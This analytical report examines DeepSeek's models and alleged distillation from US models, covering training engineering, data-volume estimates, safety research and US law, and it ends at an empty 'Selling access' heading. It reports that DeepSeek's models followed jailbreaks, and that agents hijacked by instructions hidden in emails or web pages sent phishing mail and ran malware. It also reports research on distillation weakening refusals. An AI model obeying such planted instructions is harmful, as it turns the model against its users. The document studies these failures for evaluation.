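Llama needed almost ten times as much compute per token as V3. If DeepSeek had trained a dense model of Llama's size on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, with the same chip efficiency, pre-training would have cost about $52 million. V3-Base still beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

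The drawback is that chips holding different experts constantly have to send each other data. Epoch AI estimated that, without special measures, one part of this traffic could have taken more than 11 days, and all of it longer than the whole training run. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four of its eight-chip machines. It also scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was moving.

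DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and in theory the chips can process them twice as fast. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so if one value is 1,000 times larger than the rest, scaling them all to fit it can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of values its own scale, so an outlier could distort only its own block. It also moved running totals into 32-bit numbers at regular intervals, because the H800's additions were too imprecise. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

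Another technique, compressed attention, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. To write its next token, a language model uses stored numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, the standard design would store a key and a value, each 128 numbers long, for each of 128 attention heads, or 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, about 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a compressed list from which it can reconstruct the keys and values, and the other 64 record position. This method requires extra arithmetic, which becomes substantial once a text is several thousand tokens long.

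DeepSeek also measured a gain from training V3 to predict one token further ahead. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on a programming test from 44.5 to 53.7, but lowered a general-knowledge score from 67.5 to 66.6. Everything else stayed the same, so distillation can't account for the difference.

### R1's reinforcement learning

Generating text cheaply also helped with R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write an enormous number of answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in each step of R1-Zero's training, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program compared mathematical results with known ones and ran code against tests, and it also rewarded answers in the required format. Training then made the better answers to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

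DeepSeek calculated how much better or worse an answer was by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the question provides no training signal.

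The usual alternative requires a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will score. DeepSeek's method uses a simple average instead. Because a program checked the answers, this stage also needed no human raters or teacher model to grade them.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built R1 with fine-tuning examples and further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two models suggests where outside examples could have helped.

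| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following detailed instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Quality of open-ended answers (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

If R1-Zero had no outside examples, as DeepSeek says, outputs from OpenAI's models could explain very little of R1's mathematical ability. They could explain more of its improvement at following instructions and writing helpful answers, but DeepSeek also had other ways to improve those skills. The last round of reinforcement learning alone raised the ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3, using a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on V3's judgments.

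This argument depends on DeepSeek's description of its own training. V3-Base's training data also included ChatGPT answers from the web, so R1-Zero was not completely free of OpenAI's influence. Epoch AI thought most of the difficulty in making this kind of reinforcement learning work was getting a good, cheap base model.

### How much text did DeepSeek collect?

Anthropic has published the only detailed counts of DeepSeek's alleged collection, the first of which was 150,000 exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, converted such counts into tokens. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

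At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. V3's pre-training data was at least 3,900 times larger. R1's fine-tuning set is a fairer comparison, because a teacher model's answers would normally be used in fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimated this set at 6.4 billion tokens, assuming 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each. DeepSeek has since published figures showing that the set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total.

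| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 30–75 times |
| Moonshot, reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 8–20 times |
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.3–0.9 times |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 28–70 times |

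CNAS overlooked how unevenly the exchanges were split among the three companies. In June 2026, it wrote that even if Lambert's total were divided among them, the tokens would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS used for comparison, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The comparison is fair for MiniMax but badly wrong for DeepSeek, which had about 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, those contained fewer tokens than R1's fine-tuning set.

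The July campaign was large enough to fit CNAS's description, but the estimate for it is much less reliable. The requests reportedly came from customers' coding programs, which resend much of the same material, so an exchange may contain many tokens but little new text. DeepSeek may also have saved only some of the answers for training.

These totals cover only the traffic that one provider detected. OpenAI, whose models are at the centre of the dispute, has published no equivalent total for DeepSeek. The advisory mentions "billions of tokens" for six companies, which could be less than R1's fine-tuning set or many times more. DeepSeek could also have bought other people's conversations from resellers.

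The estimates could also be too high, because grading and data cleaning usually produce only short verdicts. Anthropic's February report gave no dates for the DeepSeek activity, so those exchanges may have come too late to be used in training R1. They can indicate a plausible scale of collection, but not what was in R1's training data.

Lambert thought that 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface" of a serious experiment and would have a "negligible" effect on DeepSeek's next large model, V4. He suspected that a small team had done the work without much of the company knowing. His view is reasonable, but the number of exchanges alone doesn't prove it. R1's fine-tuning set had only 178,000 examples outside mathematics, code, science and logic, totaling about 250 million tokens. A company could produce a dataset of about that size from 150,000 good exchanges.

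### What a few billion tokens can do

DeepSeek's own experiments are good evidence that a fairly small dataset can make a large difference. DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on roughly 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to produce. It also trained the same Qwen base model directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* compares the results.

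| Model | Mathematics contest | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B with direct reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

Distillation gave the smaller model a lead of nearly 26 percentage points in the mathematics contest, and the fine-tuning cost very little compared with pre-training. The gap on MATH-500, an easier set of problems, was less than three points, probably because both models were already close to the maximum score.

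Epoch AI measured such gains by estimating how much more pre-training compute an ordinary Qwen model would need to match one distilled from R1. It would need several times as much for the science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more for the mathematics problems. Epoch AI was suspicious of such a large difference between two tests. It also warned that a distilled model may do well on the skills in its training examples and poorly elsewhere.

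The benefit also depends on the size of the student model. A distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the contest problems, while the 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could acquire the same broad range of abilities.

After considering broader evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation might let a company get close to the leading models with several times less computing power, but probably wouldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. One of its examples was the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which outperformed comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had also made other improvements, so distillation reduced the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

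None of this applies easily to R1. The Qwen students could learn from a much stronger teacher whose reasoning was fully visible. DeepSeek had no such teacher when it built R1, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Direct reinforcement learning also improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model much less than it improved V3-Base. Distillation may therefore add little to a large model that can learn well from its own attempts, even if it helps a small one a great deal.

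Some developers think this is now the normal situation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. By this account, developers use distilled text mostly as a "cold start", and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. In that stage the model must learn mainly from its own attempts, so a teacher model can't provide most of the training.

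A cold start can still help a model that almost never succeeds by itself. But DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero trained without one, and that a version built by first fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples scored lower than R1-Zero in the mathematics contest, at 59.0%. DeepSeek wanted those examples mainly to make R1's reasoning easier to read.

### The main reason, or one of several?

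US officials have made the strongest claims about distillation's importance. An unnamed official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. In the September advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

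Others consider distillation less important. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Toner told senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but was unlikely to be the only, or even the primary, factor behind their progress. She thought several others were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese researchers. She also said the public evidence didn't show how large the benefit was.

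Toner's position fits the published evidence best. The officials may know more than they can say, but they haven't released any measurement that separates the effect of distillation from that of DeepSeek's engineering. The advisory documents how much the companies allegedly collected, but collecting a lot doesn't necessarily improve a model much. Toner was speaking in April 2026, before Anthropic reported the July campaign, and distillation could have become more important to DeepSeek since then.

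CNAS argues that capable firms in a very competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" by distilling if it weren't worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, because distillation is cheap. A company would sensibly spend $200,000 on it for an improvement worth $1 million, even if the improvement made little difference to its market position.

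American AI companies buy examples and practice tasks from a large industry that employs experts to create them. China's equivalent is less developed, which CNAS also cites as a sign that Chinese developers may depend on US models for this data. Beren argues instead that China has plenty of experts who could do the work, but developers prefer to use a model because it is far cheaper and nearly as good. If so, losing access to US models would make Chinese developers' data more expensive, but they could replace much of it.

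Lambert also suggests that distillation may be worth more to a Chinese company than to an American one. A developer with enough chips can produce its own synthetic data. A company that can't get the chips can pay for a US model's answers and, in effect, use the provider's chips. In that sense, distillation partly makes up for the shortage of computing power that also encouraged DeepSeek to develop its engineering savings.

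The two kinds of saving multiply, so there is no single percentage for distillation's share. Suppose engineering cut the computing DeepSeek needed to a fifth, and distillation halved what was left. Together they would reduce it to a tenth. Someone could truthfully say that distillation had halved DeepSeek's costs, and someone else could say that engineering had mattered much more. On a logarithmic scale, which treats repeated doublings as equal steps, distillation's share would be

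$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 10}\approx 30\%$$

The causes of DeepSeek's low-cost performance are unknown. Epoch AI noted that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing to train as V3 and performed considerably worse, and attributed this to DeepSeek's better architecture and perhaps better data. The better data could have come from distillation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of architecture.

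The lag between Chinese and American models doesn't distinguish distillation from other explanations either. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. A company that distils has to wait until the teacher model is available, so it will usually be behind, but so will a company that learns from published research or has fewer chips.

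### An experiment that could decide it

The most direct test, which CNAS describes, would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS considers this out of reach because outsiders lack the original model, its training data and the distilled data. It adds that the training runs needed to isolate the effect would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

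For R1, the experiment could be much cheaper. DeepSeek has published V3-Base, so nobody would have to repeat the pre-training, and DeepSeek says R1's own training cost only $294,000. The main obstacle is that DeepSeek, or an auditor working inside the company, would have to identify every post-training example that a US model had written, graded or edited. They could then replace these with examples from DeepSeek's own models and rerun the rest of the training.

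The researchers should compare the two versions only after both have gone through the full reinforcement learning, because Javaheri and colleagues found that differences between students can almost disappear at that stage. They could then continue training the version without US data until it matched the other one. The extra chip hours would directly measure what distillation had saved. The researchers would need to train each version several times, since chance also affects the scores.

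This test would miss anything that V3-Base had learned from ChatGPT text on the web, because both versions would start from V3-Base. It would also apply only to R1, and the same test on V4 or a later model could have a different result.

Without DeepSeek's data, outsiders can do only half of the experiment, which is to train V3-Base by DeepSeek's published method without using any US model. If the result matched R1, OpenAI's outputs would have been unnecessary, though DeepSeek might have used them anyway to save time. If it fell short, the reason could be distillation or an engineering detail that DeepSeek left out of its paper.

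### V4 and later models

DeepSeek continued to rely on engineering with V4. The technical primer *DeepSeek V4* describes a new combination of attention methods that handles long texts efficiently, and new connections between layers that keep very large training runs stable. Like V3, V4 also uses mixture of experts and predicts more than one token ahead. These features make it harder to argue that DeepSeek only copies, but they don't show whose outputs it used in post-training. The exchanges that Anthropic reported for July 2026 could have helped only models that were still in training then or came later.

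Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that distillation has become a standard part of post-training for leading models, and divides it into off-policy distillation, on-policy distillation and self-distillation. Off-policy distillation includes training a student only on the teacher's text, which API customers can do. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher typically supplies its probabilities for each token, which commercial APIs generally don't return. A Chinese developer that reports using on-policy distillation is therefore probably using its own models or open-weight ones as teachers.

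Lambert argued in a later post, *How distillation is used today*, that learning from US models' outputs was becoming less important. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers accounted for more of a model's improvement before developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He thinks it remains most useful when a company moves into a new field, such as the advanced physics problems on which US models are far ahead. Even then, the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers who build leading open datasets have had trouble switching to stronger teachers. Good open-weight models can now serve as teachers too, so a developer has less need for Claude or ChatGPT.

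Grading could be an exception. CNAS notes that using a US model to judge tasks that take ten million tokens may have a very different effect from using it on tasks that take ten thousand. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies do much of this, because the strongest models are too expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning and their grades are unreliable. He acknowledges that Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude for grading, but thinks the scale was so small that DeepSeek was probably running an experiment or preparing its own grader.

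## Do models trained by distillation lose the original's safeguards?

OpenAI warned the committee that developers who copy a model's capabilities through distillation often leave its safeguards behind. Anthropic made the same argument eleven days later, writing that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by the security association ASIS International, said that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols".

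Experiments on small models partly support OpenAI's claim, because models trained by distillation can become less safe even when they learn only from harmless answers. But nobody has shown that this happened to DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek's own decisions could also explain the models' weak safeguards.

### What the teacher's text leaves out

US developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run separate classifiers that check requests and answers, and ban customers who misuse the service. Only the refusals appear in the text that a distiller collects.

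The data used to train a distilled model may contain no refusals. If the distiller asked the original model only for mathematics and code, nothing in the data teaches the student model to refuse a request for help with a weapon. The distiller can also delete any refusals that do appear by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A distiller could have an innocent reason to do this, because a refusal doesn't show the student how to solve a problem.

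Distillation can't copy the provider's classifiers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model refuses 90% of disguised dangerous requests and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful answers that remain. Only 0.5% of the requests then succeed. A student model that copied the refusals perfectly would still answer 10% of the requests, 20 times as many, because it wouldn't have the classifier. The same problem exists whenever a provider relies on safeguards outside the model.

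### Experiments on refusals

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 of the answers, all harmless, for about $12. They then gave harmful medical requests to Meditron and to the Llama model before and after its training, and another model judged the answers.

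| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 46% | 47.7% |
| Teacher | 66% | 48.9% |
| Student after distillation | 86% | 65.3% |

The training clearly made the student less safe. But the teacher itself gave more unsafe answers than the untrained student on the handwritten requests, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a student learns from a well-protected model. It also lacked a student trained on similar answers written by doctors. Without one, it's impossible to tell whether the teacher's text made the student less safe or whether any medical fine-tuning would have done the same. Jahan and Sun acknowledge earlier research in which small amounts of fine-tuning disrupted refusals.

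*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks weakened students' existing refusals across several model families. The template, the fixed wording placed around each request during training, could make the damage worse, so how much safety a student loses depends partly on how its developer trains it.

Other ways of teaching a model to reason can also weaken its safeguards. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distillation with direct fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On harmless prompts, distilled models produced stereotyped content in 10.5% of cases, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But in one attack test they leaked private information only 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5%. On some measures, distillation preserved good behaviour better than the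 other two methods, so a developer that avoided it could have ended up with a less safe model.

Developers can also use distillation to pass on safety. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers adjusted a teacher model until it refused nearly everything, then used it to train student models in safety. The students didn't copy its refusals of harmless requests. Safety transferred less completely in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), where students that learned safety from a teacher's reasoning varied in how safe they became, and a larger or more capable teacher wasn't always better.

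Safety is less likely to transfer if nobody works on it. *DART* (2026) reports that student models learning to judge when demographic differences matter acquired the teacher's reasoning but not the "implicit constraints" that kept its answers safe. The full training procedure, which included repairs, produced a model that was more accurate and less toxic than the one the researchers started with.

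### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can sometimes acquire a trait that never appears in its training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
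2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model for this to work, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains. DeepSeek trained V3-Base itself, so its models don't meet that condition with ChatGPT or Claude. If this worked between any two models, DeepSeek's could inherit some of Claude's caution, as well as hidden faults, from mathematics answers alone.

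Later experiments mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skills transfer. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and a student built on the same model became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as before.

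The condition has exceptions, though. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer even between base models that didn't share initial weights, training data or architecture.

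Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on a cheap training method called LoRA. It leaves a layer's original weights $W_0$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ controls its size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, rank 8 means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when they tested the student with different instructions from those used in training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that LoRA wasn't necessary for subliminal learning in its experiments on base models.

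Subliminal learning is therefore a weak reason to expect DeepSeek's models to inherit safeguards or faults from a US model. Any trait they acquired more likely came from examples that showed it openly.

### Following censorship from teacher to student

Censorship is a convenient trait for testing this because DeepSeek's models have it and most American models don't. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't flag. DeepSeek's V3 censored 13.4% of them, though choosing prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the difference between the two models. The Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored very few of the prompts.

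The researchers then added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model on them. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores were largely unaffected. With only ten censored answers in the training data, the censorship rate was still 82%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects.

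This result weakens the argument that students lose refusals because refusals are rare in the teacher's output. If about 1% of the examples are refusals on one subject, a student may learn them very well unless the developer removes them. The result also suggests that adding basic refusals takes little effort. However, the student was itself a Chinese model, which may have made it easier to teach. Reciting a stock answer about Taiwan is also simpler than recognising a disguised request for a weapon.

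Censorship can also carry over to a student model with an American base. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and found signs that it had memorised answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. Naseh and colleagues thought it plausible that DeepSeek's distillation data had included some censored answers.

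Without such answers in the training data, a student model may not inherit its teacher's censorship. The AI company CTGT used DeepSeek's V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, a post by CTGT's founder under the name cgorlla, describes a test with 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China with one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points out of 100 between the Chinese and non-Chinese versions. Every student model's gap stayed within one point of the gap in the original model it was trained from.

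That is what we would expect from the research on subliminal learning, since the models were built on different base models and the training data contained nothing politically sensitive about China. But Albergotti (2026) noted in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT had tested only one pair of models and hadn't tested general safety refusals. CTGT also sells distilled models, so it has an interest in reassuring customers, although it published its prompts and code.

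The memo's complaint about DeepSeek's censorship was justified, but the censorship reflects what DeepSeek wanted its models to do. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that the original R1 often withheld facts or avoided sensitive terms, while the May 2025 update, R1-0528, stated Party positions outright. If Anthropic was right about why DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives", DeepSeek was using an American model to help add a restriction that model didn't have.

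### How DeepSeek's models performed in US government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

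| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Agents following an attacker's instructions | 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | Baseline |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |

In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the other two were presumably even easier to misuse.

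TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar figures for requests involving phishing, malware and other restricted uses. When testers used public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and the US models in 5% to 12%.

CAISI described its findings as preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. Some of the American advantage could also have come from protections that run alongside GPT-5 and Opus 4. TechRepublic reported that CAISI ran the models from their weights, without the developers' own services, but it could do this only with DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public. A separate score for gpt-oss would be a fairer comparison, but NIST's summary doesn't include one. Even so, a gap between 94% and 8% is too large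 to dismiss on these grounds.

CAISI tested DeepSeek again in April 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost, not harmful requests, hijacking or censorship. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the cybersecurity challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Missing safeguards do less harm when a model is less capable, but CAISI put DeepSeek only about eight months behind the leading American models. *Security Stress Test*, by the safety research group FAR.AI, found that V4 Pro refused direct harmful requests but that its safeguards failed under attack.

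### Distillation or DeepSeek's own decisions?

CAISI's results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but they don't show why. V3-Base had no finished set of safeguards for distillation to remove. Any developer that starts with a model like it has to add refusals during post-training, whether its other examples come from ChatGPT, its own models or human experts. A developer that spent little time on preventing jailbreaks would get a vulnerable model whichever source it used.

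DeepSeek did some of this work, including training a safety grader for R1. In its Nature paper, it evaluated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of an early version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported better results when it added a separate risk-control system. Someone who downloads R1's weights doesn't automatically get that system, just as a distiller doesn't get a US provider's classifiers.

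DeepSeek later published less about its safety testing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says the system card for V3.2, DeepSeek's December 2025 model, mentions no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing them. The article also notes that users can easily remove the guardrails from an open-weight model. Even a perfect copy of Claude's refusals would therefore give limited protection once DeepSeek had released the weights.

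No published study isolates distillation as the cause of weak safeguards in a DeepSeek model. To measure distillation's effect on capability, CNAS described comparing a model trained with US models' outputs to one trained without them. The same experiment could also test the effect on safeguards if both versions received the same safety training. Distillation would be the likely cause if only the version trained with US outputs failed CAISI's jailbreak tests, while the safety training would be at fault if both failed.

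A more modest version of OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on that experiment. The Frontier Model Forum says the danger arises when someone replicates a model's capabilities "without replicating the corresponding safety measures". On this view, distillation is dangerous if it gives powerful capabilities sooner to a developer that protects them poorly, even if it doesn't remove any safeguards. The size of the danger depends on how much capability distillation adds. Nobody has published a measurement of how much DeepSeek's models gained from American ones in biology and chemistry, the fields OpenAI singled out in the memo.

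## Is this kind of distillation illegal, and is OpenAI's complaint consistent?

According to Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, whether distillation is illegal in the US depends on how the developer gained access to the teacher model and which contracts or statutes limited that access. The law is therefore less clear-cut than some descriptions of DeepSeek's alleged distillation, which the Select Committee called "unlawful" in 2025 and others have called theft.

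The accusation combines training a model on ChatGPT's answers, breaking a promise not to do so, lying about one's identity, and selling access to people OpenAI doesn't serve. A developer could do any of these without the others, and the training is the hardest to challenge in court.

### Training on the answers

To win a copyright case, OpenAI would have to own a copyright in its models' answers and show that DeepSeek copied protected expression. US copyright requires a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for copyright, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. The Office also rejected the argument that the law should change to counter foreign companies distilling American models.

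Even if a person contributed enough to an output to count as its author, that person would normally be the customer. OpenAI's contracts also give customers whatever rights exist in the output. So if DeepSeek's employees requested the answers themselves, any copyright might belong to the people OpenAI would be suing.

OpenAI could argue instead that the student model copies the teacher model itself. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright covers a model's weights, which may be purely functional. A distiller also never sees the weights. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to the reverse engineering that US courts permitted in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, where companies studied a competitor's product to learn how it worked. The comparison assumes lawful access, which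 OpenAI disputes. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also found that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law.

A trade-secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and a defendant who acquired or used it improperly. A model's ordinary answers are a poor candidate for a trade secret, since OpenAI sells them to the public. Federal law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes a theory that avoids these problems by treating everything the model has learned as the secret. That theory is difficult to apply to distillation because a distiller receives text, from which its own model has to form its own internal representations.

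In *Compulife v. Newman*, one appeals court accepted that pieces of public information can together amount to a trade secret. It allowed a claim over the mass scraping of online life insurance quotes because the defendant had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), Bahrad Sokhansanj says he thinks the case helps the labs very little, because it involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied software code. Toner suggested to senators that trade secret law could fit more closely where distillation recreates a competitor's training data, which could potentially count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

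Hidden reasoning is a much better candidate for trade-secret protection than the answers, because OpenAI withholds it from every customer. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of obtaining such chains from Claude, and OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of getting past similar protection. The federal statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so using a false name could defeat the reverse-engineering defence. OpenAI would still have to prove that DeepSeek got genuine reasoning traces, not a plausible imitation that the model wrote on request.

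### Breaking the terms of service

For a contract claim, OpenAI has to show that DeepSeek agreed to its terms, broke them and harmed OpenAI by doing so. Toner told senators that all three leading US labs considered the activity they had detected to be a contractual violation.

But it may be hard to show that DeepSeek agreed to OpenAI's terms. An employee who opens an account accepts them, but if the employee buys access from a reseller, whoever opened the reseller's account accepted them instead. Henderson and Lemley explain that the terms bind only people who deal with the AI company, not those who later read the output, so a developer can train on answers that strangers have posted online without breaching any contract of its own. OpenAI could accuse DeepSeek of inducing a reseller to break its contract, but it would have to prove that DeepSeek knew about the contract and meant to cause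 the breach.

Even a clear promise might not be enough. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that bans copying material copyright law leaves free, because the contract would in effect create a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing are especially vulnerable, since they may also conflict with antitrust law and other public policies. OpenAI would also have trouble putting a figure on its losses, because nobody has measured how much DeepSeek gained.

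### False names and evaded bans

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly, ruling that users exceed their access only when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, whatever their purpose. A customer with a valid account who secretly trains a competing model on OpenAI's outputs breaks the company's terms but probably doesn't violate this law.

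Sokhansanj sees a more promising case against someone who returns under a false identity after a provider has cut them off. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeal court upheld the convictions of defendants who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. OpenAI could argue that using a stranger's API key to get round a ban is similar. The defence could reply that the defendants in *Cuomo* took existing records about other people, whereas ChatGPT writes a new answer for whoever asks. It's also unclear whether getting round a block on Chinese internet addresses would be enough to support such a case.

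CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone used electronic communications to obtain money or property by deliberately lying about something important. Location counts as important if OpenAI would have refused service had it known the truth. Paying the full price might not be a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a lie used to obtain a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't intend the victim to lose money. Identifying the property taken is harder, because OpenAI gives up ownership of the answers. A prosecutor might have to argue that the property was the computing time used to produce them.

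### Selling access

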